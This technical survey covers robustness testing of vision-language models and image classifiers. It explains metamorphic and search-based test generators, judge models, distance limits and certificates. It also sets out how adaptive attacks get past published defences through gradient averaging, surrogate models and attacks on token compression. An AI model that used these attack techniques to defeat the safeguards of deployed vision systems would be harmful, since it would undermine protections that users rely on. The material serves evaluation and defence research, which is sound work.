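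Testers also need to check what the judge rejects, since a strict judge can have high precision and still discard many real failures. The students agreed with 85% to 95% of the rejections they examined. The judge also gave inconsistent verdicts on 2.8% of the candidates with both inputs altered. It labeled the correct answer to an image-only or text-only variant as unchanged, but then marked an output that matched the reference answers as incorrect.

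Commercial models add another source of error because the same input can produce different outputs. Duan and colleagues therefore ran each candidate from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash five more times and counted a failure only if at least three of the new outputs were wrong. Between 2.3% and 4.7% of the unaltered seeds gave varying outputs. Without the repeats, some of this variation could have been mistaken for an effect of the edits.

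### Why the filter and the judge come from other model families

Duan and colleagues used OpenCLIP for the image filter rather than SigLIP because two of the tested model families, PaliGemma and Qwen3-VL, build on SigLIP encoders. A filter that used the tested model's own encoder would tend to reject the images that disturb that encoder most, as a self-bounded limit does. It could also wrongly accept a variant with a missing object if the encoder does not register the absence, which could also cause the model to miss the change.

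None of the tested models belongs to the judge's family, Llama. A judge closely related to the tested model might misread the same detail and accept a wrong output as correct.

Using different model families makes shared errors less likely but doesn't rule them out, because the seeds come from public datasets that both the judge and the tested models may have seen during training. Comparing the judge with people is still the only direct check on errors that all the models share.

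### Attributing a failure to a combination of edits

When an altered image and an altered text together produce an error, either edit alone might have been enough to cause it. VLTest checks this with four matched inputs: the seed, the altered image with the original text, the original image with the altered text, and both edits together. It attributes a failure to the combination only if the model answers the first three correctly and the fourth incorrectly. The judge must also confirm that all four have the same correct answer.

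In one published example, the seed is an image of donuts with a question about their colour, and the model answers "brown". It still answers "brown" when VLTest changes only the shading of the donuts or only rewords the question as "Which color do these donuts have?". With both edits, the model answers "yellow", an error that testing images and questions separately would not have found.

All four inputs, including those with the "original" image, use an image that has passed through VQGAN. Encoding and decoding a picture can change its colours, small objects or lettering even when VLTest replaces no codes. This reconstruction changed the correct answer for 2% to 6% of the seeds, which VLTest dropped. It changed the model's output on 4% to 9% of the remaining seeds. If the text-only test used the untouched photograph, the tester could mistake an effect of the reconstruction for an effect of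 the combined edits.

Of the 110,152 candidates with both inputs altered, 77.5% passed all the checks. Checking the combined input removed 19.7%. Checking the image-only and text-only inputs removed only another 2.8%, but these checks provide the evidence that the failure needs both edits.

Two edits that each preserve the correct answer can change it when combined. Suppose a picture shows a scarlet cup and the question is "Is the cup red?". Darkening the cup to crimson leaves the answer at "yes", as does asking "Is the cup scarlet?" about the original picture. With both edits, the answer becomes "no" because the cup is now crimson. The judge found a change of this kind in 8.3% of the candidates with both inputs altered, so a tester has to check the altered picture and question together.

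### The additive-margin test

Even when a failure needs both edits, their effects may simply add up. VLTest tests for this using the model's output scores. The margin η is the log-probability of the best reference answer minus that of the wrong answer the model gave to the combined input. A positive margin means that the model prefers the correct answer. If the effects add up, the margin for both edits should be

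η(both) = η(image only) + η(text only) − η(seed).

In the following invented cases, both models fail on the combined input by the same amount.

| Input | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Image edit only | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Text edit only | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Both edits, predicted | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Both edits, measured | −0.1 | −0.1 |

In the first case, the image edit lowers the margin by 0.8 and the text edit lowers it by 1.5. If their effects simply add, the two edits together should lower it by 2.3, from 2.0 to −0.3, which means a wrong answer. Duan and colleagues call this an additive failure. In the second case, the same calculation leaves a margin of 0.6, which should still mean a correct answer. The model fails anyway, so the two edits must have affected each other, and the failure counts as an interaction.

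Interactions made up 16.5% of the 84,768 failures that the test could classify. In the other 83.5%, two moderate effects added up to an error. The measured margin was usually a little higher than the predicted one, as in the first case, so the two effects tended to offset each other slightly.

Which type a failure belongs to can depend on the scale of the scores, because effects that add up in log-probabilities may not add up in probabilities. Both types are real errors on valid inputs, and tests that change only the image or only the text would miss them.

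Duan and colleagues also ran the method on general-purpose models. For every 1,000 combined tests of Qwen3-VL-8B, it found 148 to 250 failures that needed both edits, depending on the task. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B had 112 to 176, and the rates for GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash were between 122 and 194. VLTest uses only seeds that the model answers correctly, so each model had its own set and the rates can't be used to rank the models.

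### MoST: a search that balances damage and distance

VLTest filters variants after generating them. MoST, presented in *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (Weissl, Breitembach and Stocco, 2026), instead makes distance part of the search. It tests localisation, in which the model returns a box around each requested object. MoST can blur an image, add noise, fog or snow, shift its colours or cover parts of it. It can also misspell the prompt, add irrelevant text or replace words with synonyms or similar-sounding words, such as "ella font" for "elephant".

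MoST uses an evolutionary search. It starts with 50 combinations of edits, keeps the better ones, varies them and repeats this for up to 100 generations. The search tries to lower three numbers at once: the accuracy of the boxes, the distance between the images and the distance between the prompts. It stops early if it finds a test that meets three conditions:

- the overlap between the predicted and correct boxes is at most 0.25,
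- the root-mean-square change to the colour values, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 0.1,
- the cosine distance between the prompt embeddings is at most 0.3.

The overlap is the area that two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover. If the correct and predicted boxes are both 10×10 pixels and the predicted one is shifted 6 pixels sideways, they share 40 pixels and cover 160, so the overlap is 40/160 = 0.25. MoST only starts from images where the model's box overlaps the correct one by at least 0.5, which in this example means a shift of at most about 3 pixels.

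MoST's limit, a root-mean-square change of 0.1, is large. It corresponds to a PSNR of 20 · log₁₀(1/0.1) = 20 dB, and changing every colour value by 25.5 on the 0–255 scale would just meet it. An L∞ limit of 8/255 guarantees a PSNR of at least 30.1 dB, so MoST's limit allows about ten times the mean squared error. MoST tests for failures under conditions such as fog and blur, and its changes can be plainly visible.

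These three numbers are also only stopping conditions, so a search that reaches its last generation without meeting all of them can still return a test that exceeds a distance limit. Changing a number or an object in a prompt often has little effect on its embedding, so the prompt condition, which does not check entailment, can accept such a change.

### Malformed answers as failures

Weissl and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL-4B, Kimi-VL, InternVL3.5-8B and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni. The prompt told each model to return its boxes in JSON, a structured text format. A model can fail by placing a box badly, returning no boxes or writing JSON that software can't read. The table shows how the failure rate changes as each type of failure is added to the count.

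| Model and images | Edits | Badly placed boxes | Plus empty answers | Plus malformed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, one object | image | 4.2% | 5.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-VL, one object | text | 43.2% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-VL, one object | both | 52.6% | 89.5% | 92.6% |
| Kimi-VL, several kinds of object | image | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Kimi-VL, several kinds of object | text | 8% | 8% | 96% |
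| Kimi-VL, several kinds of object | both | 16% | 16% | 92% |

Almost all of Kimi-VL's failures in these rows are malformed answers. They would matter in a robot whose software expects JSON, but they don't show that the model could no longer locate the objects. A tester who wants to measure localisation should report them separately, as Weissl and colleagues do. The Kimi-VL rows also cover only about 25 images, because the model failed on the other 75 before any edit.

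Changing only the prompt caused more failures than changing only the image for Qwen3-VL, and for Nemotron in some settings. Changing only the image was never significantly more effective than changing only the prompt or changing both. Changing both caused failures about as often as changing only the prompt, but it needed significantly smaller prompt changes in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and image type. Setting a separate limit for each input can therefore hide how little change a model tolerates when both inputs vary.

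### Asking people whether a test is fair

MoST has no judge that checks each test, so the evidence that its tests are fair comes from a study with people. Online workers made 2,976 assessments of 144 generated tests. In each assessment, they saw the altered image and the altered prompt, and either drew the requested boxes or rejected the task as unclear. They found the task understandable in 60.2% of assessments for tests that targeted Nemotron, 63.3% for Qwen3-VL, 70.6% for InternVL and 75.9% for Kimi-VL.

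Workers rejected Qwen3-VL tests mainly because of unclear prompts. They rejected 21.6% of tasks for the prompt and 11.5% for the image. The search had adapted to use prompt edits, which worked well against Qwen3-VL but also confused people. Some of the failures it found in Qwen3-VL may therefore come from prompts that people couldn't follow either.

When workers accepted a task, their boxes overlapped the correct ones by 0.47 to 0.54 on average, compared with 0.01 to 0.24 for the models. Even if every rejected task counts as zero, people scored 0.30 to 0.42, so unclear inputs can't explain all the model failures. However, people's boxes were not very accurate, since their average on accepted tasks was close to the 0.5 that a model needed before MoST would use an image.

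Workers often disagreed about which tasks were understandable. Weissl and colleagues report an agreement score of κ = 0.2. With two possible decisions, this score equals (P − 0.5)/0.5, where P is the chance that two workers make the same decision about the same test, so P is 0.6. Workers accepted 67.5% of tasks on average. If every test were equally likely to be accepted, two workers would still agree 0.675² + 0.325² = 56% of the time. The actual 60% is only slightly higher, so one worker's decision is weak evidence of whether a particular test is fair.

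Low effort may be part of the reason, since workers received about €2 for 48 tasks. The study also reports no acceptance rate for unaltered images and prompts, so a tester can't tell how many rejections were due to the edits rather than to crowded pictures or hasty workers.

### MetaVLM: distance without looking at the image

*Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) introduces MetaVLM, which tests models that could help underwater robots find rubbish. MetaVLM uses the same kind of evolutionary search as MoST but has weaker checks. The search combines up to six image changes, including rotation by up to 5 degrees, zooming by a factor of 0.7 to 1.3 and sideways shifts of up to 3%.

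MetaVLM calculates distance from the settings of these changes, without comparing the two images. It divides each setting's deviation from normal by the largest deviation allowed, then adds the results. A rotation of 2.5 degrees with a shift of 3% has a distance of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. This is quick to compute, but a shift across empty water gets the same distance as an equal shift that pushes a bottle out of the frame.

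The method also assumes that none of the changes affects the correct answer. BLIP has to count the animals, plants, objects and pieces of rubbish in a picture, and any change in a count is treated as a violation. Zooming in by a factor of 1.3 and cropping the result to the original size would remove about 41% of the picture's area. If the crop removed a fish near the edge, a lower count would be correct. Zooming on its own accounted for 38.1% of the violations that the search found for BLIP, more than any other change. Yousaf and colleagues report no check by people or by a judge model to separate real errors from cases where the count should have changed.

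For CLIP, a violation means that the confidence score of any category changed by at least a set threshold, even if CLIP's top category stayed the same. When the search applied two changes to an image, 97.7% of its tests were violations at a threshold of 1%, 39.8% at 3% and 4.6% at 5%. Yousaf and colleagues selected the 30 seed images because BLIP classified them correctly, so CLIP may have misclassified some of them before any change.

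The search found violations with fewer changes than random testing did. With a single change, 92.8% of its tests altered one of BLIP's counts, compared with 37.8% of random tests. These percentages measure how often BLIP's output changed. To turn them into failure rates, a tester would have to recount the objects in the altered pictures.

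## What a robustness score under a distance limit shows

One valid failure proves that a model has a weakness at the chosen limit, but a failed search doesn't prove that the model is robust. Write R(ε) for the true robust accuracy, the share of seeds for which the model answers correctly on every permitted image. An attack tries only some of those images, so

R(ε) ≤ share of seeds that survive the attack.

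Testers can tighten this upper bound by running several attacks and counting a seed as robust only if none of them causes an error. Suppose one attack causes errors on seeds 1 to 40 out of 100 and another on seeds 31 to 60. Their individual robust accuracies are 60% and 70%, but at least one attack succeeds on each of seeds 1 to 60, so the combined robust accuracy is 40%. The average of the two individual scores, 65%, has no useful meaning.

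The bound holds only if the failures are valid. If an attack exceeds the limit or changes the correct answer, the measured accuracy can fall below the true accuracy. The bound also applies only to the seeds in the test. If 11 of 100 randomly chosen seeds survive, the share of all similar images that would survive the same attack could be from about 6% to 19%.

Certificates give a lower bound on R(ε). A certificate is a mathematical proof that no permitted change alters the model's answer for a given seed. If a model has a certificate for 30% of seeds that it answers correctly, and 55% survive the best known attack, R(ε) lies between 30% and 55%. This assumes that no permitted change alters the correct answer. One common method, randomised smoothing, combines the model's answers to many noisy copies of an image, often about 1,000, and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. LipSim's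 certificates apply to the distance measure, not to the tested model's answers.

### Robustness curves

A score at one limit can give a misleading ranking. The following invented robust accuracies are for two models at five L∞ limits.

| Model | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 74% | 51% | 18% | 2% |
| B | 84% | 72% | 60% | 41% | 15% |

A tester who uses only 1/255 would choose model A, and one who uses only 4/255 would choose model B. The full curve shows that A is better on untouched images but loses accuracy faster.

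A test of real VLMs shows a similar reversal. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen2.5-VL-7B with LVR, a model built on it that does part of its reasoning in continuous vectors instead of words. On V\*, a benchmark about details in pictures, Qwen scored 42.0% on untouched images and LVR 72.0%. After a white-box attack at 4/255, Qwen scored 8.7% and LVR 0.3%. The attack targeted the answer the model preferred just before it began reasoning, so it may work less well against a model that then writes out its reasoning. This could explain part of Qwen's advantage under attack.

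A true robustness curve cannot rise as the distance limit grows, because every image within 2/255 is also within 4/255. If a measured curve rises, the search at the larger limit missed failures found at the smaller one. Testers can correct this by counting each failure at all larger limits too.

Curves also show when a defence is tuned to one limit. Several methods protect CLIP without retraining by correcting each image when the model receives it. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) points out that these methods usually fix the strength of the correction for a narrow range of limits, although nobody knows in advance how large a perturbation will be.

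### Training under one distance and testing under another

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether adversarial training against one kind of attack also makes a classifier robust to others. They trained each classifier on 100 ImageNet categories against one kind of attack, then tested it against five kinds, with limits chosen to make the changes about equally visible. In the last column, a photograph counts only if the classifier withstood all five.

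| Training | Untouched | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| L∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

Robustness to L∞ changes hardly carried over to L2 changes, but the robustness gained from L2 training carried over fairly well to L∞ changes. A high score under one distance therefore doesn't imply a high score under another.

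The last row is for perceptual adversarial training, which uses a limit on LPIPS. It looks for model parameters θ that solve

minimise over θ: average of max loss( f(x′), y ) over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The inner search has to run throughout training, so Laidlaw and colleagues used a faster version of their Lagrangian attack. It doesn't adjust the penalty weight between runs or project the image back within the limit at the end. Some images therefore exceed the limit, which does little harm in training, although it would be unacceptable in a test.

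The perceptually trained classifier was not trained on any of the five attacks, yet it withstood all five on 32.5% of photographs. This is probably because LPIPS gives similar distances to different changes that people find equally visible. An L∞ limit wide enough to include a slight warp would also include very strong noise. However, perceptual training lowered accuracy on untouched photographs by 16.5 percentage points compared with ordinary training.

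The 32.5% was still an upper bound, since the full Lagrangian attack reduced this classifier's accuracy to 2.4%. Some of that attack's changes were easier to see, but the result shows that withstanding five attacks is weak evidence that a classifier will withstand a sixth.

Later work confirmed part of this result and qualified another part. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 trained defences in *MultiRobustBench*, using nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each on CIFAR-10, a set of thumbnail photographs in ten categories. For every attack, they scored a model by dividing its accuracy by that of a reference network trained against that attack, then multiplying by 100. A model with 30% accuracy where the reference has 60% scores 50.

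When the models were ranked by their worst scores, two perceptually trained models came first and second, but with scores of only 3.30 and 3.04. Since the reference cannot exceed 100% accuracy, a score of 3.30 means the model's accuracy was at most 3.3% under its worst attack, below the 10% that random guessing among ten categories would get.

Perceptual training did less well in the ranking by average score. The leading model scored 67.8 and was trained on three pixel norms with extra data. The runner-up scored 65.4 and was trained on L2 changes with a million extra synthetic images. Dai and colleagues then added a million synthetic images to perceptual training and reached 69.1, which they describe as better than any model in the ranking. However, they measured this score with weaker pixel attacks, which produce higher scores. The extra images did not improve the worst score.

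Longer perceptual training raised the average score. It also lowered the worst score, mainly because the model became weaker against an attack that stretches the image. Attacks that move pixels were generally the hardest to resist. No model scored above 38.5 on the stretching attack, even though the perceptual set includes many small distortions. These results all come from classifiers, so how far robustness carries over between distances in VLMs remains to be measured.

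### When the correct answer changes within the limit

Under the usual measure of robust accuracy, a model gets credit for keeping its answer even if a permitted change has altered the correct one, as with the edited 3 that people read as a 5. Tramèr and colleagues call such an input an invariance adversarial example. The four possible outcomes are as follows.

| | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer |
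|---|---|---|
| Correct answer unchanged | correct | failure by oversensitivity |
| Correct answer changed | invariance failure | may be correct |

A change to an input can stay within the distance limit and still change the correct answer. If a tester counts only changed outputs as failures, the score for these inputs will be wrong. It overstates robustness when the model wrongly keeps its old answer, which is called an invariance failure, and understates robustness when the model correctly responds to the new content.

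Training for a larger distance limit can make invariance failures more common. Suppose the nearest image that people read as a 5 is 20 pixels away from a certain 3, and the same 3 shifted sideways is 60 pixels away. A model trained with a limit below 20 may still fail on the shifted 3, while training with a limit of 60 forces the model to call the 5 a 3. No limit gets both cases right, because any limit large enough to include the shifted 3 also includes the 5.

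Tramèr and colleagues found this effect in several classifiers. One of them, Binary-ABS, had a measured robust accuracy of 60% when each pixel could change by up to 40% of its range. When edits within that limit changed which digit people saw, Binary-ABS agreed with people only 8% of the time, compared with 51% for a classifier with no defence. Training with small random rotations and shifts made robust classifiers agree with people more often, but those trained for large limits still agreed less often than the undefended one.

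Certificates have the same weakness. On 100 automatically edited digits, a classifier certified on 87% of test digits gave the original label 96% of the time, but it matched the label people gave the edited image only 63% of the time.

Photographs are less affected at small limits, but the limits in many VLM tests are not always small enough to rule out the problem. Tramèr and colleagues cite a pattern of at most 16/255 that can make a picture of a cat look like a shower-curtain print, while random noise of the same size means nothing to a viewer. They also replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an L2 distance of 19, which is equivalent to changing every colour value in a 224×224 image by 12 or 13 steps. An even smaller change can alter the correct answer to a question about a small object, such as the number of birds in a flock after one distant bird is removed.

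*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests both kinds of error in text. It gives a VLM's encoders an image with its caption, several paraphrases, and captions in which one object, colour or number is wrong. Paraphrases should leave the similarity between image and text about the same, and the wrong captions should lower it. Suppose the original caption scores 0.30, a paraphrase 0.29, and a caption with the wrong number of dogs 0.30. The model would look very stable if tested only on paraphrases, even though the wrong number didn't lower its score.

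### Perturbations that sway people

Distance limits are based on the assumption that small perturbations don't affect people. Elsayed and colleagues challenged this assumption in 2018. They showed people altered photographs for less than a tenth of a second, and found that perturbations designed to fool several networks also made these viewers choose the wrong category more often.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested for weaker effects by asking people which of two altered pictures looked more like a certain category. The perturbations biased people's choices in the same direction as networks' choices.

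Such a bias is much smaller than a changed answer. If 55 of 100 people say that one of two elephant pictures looks slightly more like a clock, all 100 may still call both pictures elephants. The result shows that people do respond to these perturbations, but the correct answer to "What animal is this?" stays the same.

The bias can matter for close judgements. If viewers are evenly split over whether a blurred face is smiling, even a slight bias could change the majority answer. A tester who asks such questions should have people judge the altered image, because their answers about the seed image may no longer apply.

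Researchers disagree about how closely people's labels for adversarial images match those of networks. In 2019, *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reported that people could reliably anticipate the labels machines would give such images, including patterns that look like television static. A year later, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found weak agreement that varied greatly between participants and images. It attributed much of the agreement to educated guesses from features such as colour, helped by the small number of answer choices. When the researchers controlled for such factors, agreement fell almost to chance. Both papers asked people to match a machine's label, a different task from answering a question about a slightly altered photograph.

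### Searches that fail for the wrong reason

A model can withstand an attack because the gradient is no use for guiding the search, which researchers call gradient masking. For example, software might round every colour value to the nearest multiple of 10 before the model receives it. Both 123 and 124 become 120, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. PGD then leaves the image unchanged, and the model seems perfectly robust. But 126 rounds to 130, so raising the value from 123 by 3 can still alter the answer.

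Resizing, compression and random noise can cause similar problems. If a tester can't rewrite one of these steps in differentiable form, they can instead compute the perturbation on a version of the model without the step and then try it on the full model. If the step is random, the tester can average the gradient over many random draws.

Several checks can expose a weak search. With an L∞ limit of 255/255, the attacker may replace the image with any other, so accuracy should fall to 0%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machine learning for reading ballots, found that one multi-step attack still left a network with 16% accuracy at this limit. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) warns that a search may also be weak if a one-step attack finds errors where multi-step attacks find none. The paper reports that starting from several random points can raise the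 attack's success rate by 10% or more, and advises testers to use different types of attack instead of many similar ones.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) shows how much a careful search can change a score. The defence makes several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of a network. The researchers attacked it with a distance limit of 8/255 on 100 test images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. AutoAttack is a standard package of four attacks. Rows in the table that begin with a plus sign add to the PGD attack above them.

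| Attack | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + computed on a version that simply averages the layers | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more draws, adjusted steps and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second adapted attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

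The defence did not change between rows, so the entire drop from 61.8% to 10.9% comes from better searches. Before building the stronger attack, Zhang and colleagues also checked the original evaluation by retraining the network's last layer so that every image had an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found only 60% of them. Perturbations made on the defence looked like the target category, for example with cat-like shapes, but this was poor evidence of robustness, even though it had helped make the defence seem trustworthy.

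An attack can contain errors too. In the first version of this evaluation, each stage of the attack measured the limit from the previous stage's output instead of from the seed, so the perturbation could reach k times 8/255 after k stages. This made the defence look weaker than it was. One of the defence's designers found the mistake. For the corrected PGD attack, the researchers saved the final images and checked them with a separate program.

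### Attackers who know about the defence

An adaptive evaluation assumes that the attacker knows the defence and designs the search around it. Many tests of CLIP defences assume a less informed attacker. *FPT-Noise* (2025) adds protective noise to each image and reports that this raises average robust accuracy by about 52 percentage points under ten-step PGD at a distance limit of 1/255. The attackers in this test had the model's weights but didn't know that the defence existed, so the result applies to such attackers and can't be used to estimate worst-case accuracy.

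*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) uses PGD as a defence, perturbing each incoming image once more, and acknowledges that adaptive attacks have got past earlier defences of this type. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) later weakened the earlier claim by using a longer search, PGD with 100 steps at 4/255, against which the method gave only limited robustness.

Adaptive evaluation of large models takes a lot of computing power. The strongest PGD attack on the ensemble defence used up to 400 steps with up to 100 random draws each, or up to 40,000 gradient computations per image. With a VLM, each of those computations would involve billions of parameters. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that outside researchers broke more than 50 published defences with adaptive attacks. It predicts fewer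 such checks for large language models, because many researchers lack the computing power or the incentive.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that problems with large models are also harder to define and evaluate. Much of their argument is about vague goals, such as preventing harmful output, and applies less to tests with a correct answer and a distance limit. They regard robustness to small pixel changes as necessary but not sufficient, and report that even this problem remains largely unsolved. Two of their other concerns apply directly to VLM tests: gradient searches work poorly on text, and companies update closed models without notice, so a later team may not be able to reproduce a score.

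Efficiency measures can also change the result. Some VLM software discards image tokens that seem unimportant to reduce the language model's processing. *Less Is More -- Until It Breaks* (2026) found that models which generally withstood small random noise became highly vulnerable under this compression, especially when fewer tokens were kept. Because each token is either kept or discarded, the selection step also blocks gradients, so a standard attack on the compressed model may understate the weakness.

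*Still There, No Longer Seen* (2026) measured failures that occur only after compression. It perturbed images so that the compressor would discard the relevant tokens, then ran each image with and without compression. On average, for 20.35% of images, the model answered correctly with all the tokens but incorrectly after compression. The attack succeeded on only 6.92% of images when the model kept all the tokens. A robustness score for the full model can therefore greatly overstate the robustness of the compressed version that people use.

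### Worst cases and ordinary failure rates

Robust accuracy depends on whether a failure exists within the limit, however rare. Suppose a model fails on one in a million permitted versions of an image. The image counts as a failure if an attack finds one of those versions, but a random sample of 1,000 versions would include one only about 0.1% of the time. A model with robust accuracy near zero may therefore seldom fail in ordinary use.

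Chen and colleagues tested VLMs with random noise and with an attack, both at a limit of 4/255. On MMStar, a general set of questions about images, random noise lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy from 56.0% to 30.0% and LVR's from 62.0% to 53.0%. The attack lowered accuracy to 18.3% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11.3% for LVR. LVR scored higher than Qwen2.5-VL under random noise but lower under attack, so neither score can substitute for the other.

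To estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use, a tester has to sample the changes that users' images undergo, such as compression, cropping and camera noise, in realistic proportions. If 300 independent samples produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 1%. This bound applies only to the kinds of change sampled, and it doesn't measure how often an attacker who searches for failures would find one.

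Some tests fall between the two. Chen and colleagues test language models on maths problems by putting irrelevant sentences containing numbers, taken from a fixed pool, in front of each question. They call the result a measure of average robustness, but they count a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly with every sentence in the pool. If each sentence independently had a 2% chance of causing an error, 36% of questions would count as correct with a pool of 50 sentences and 0.2% with a pool of 300. The model's average error rate would be 2% in both cases.
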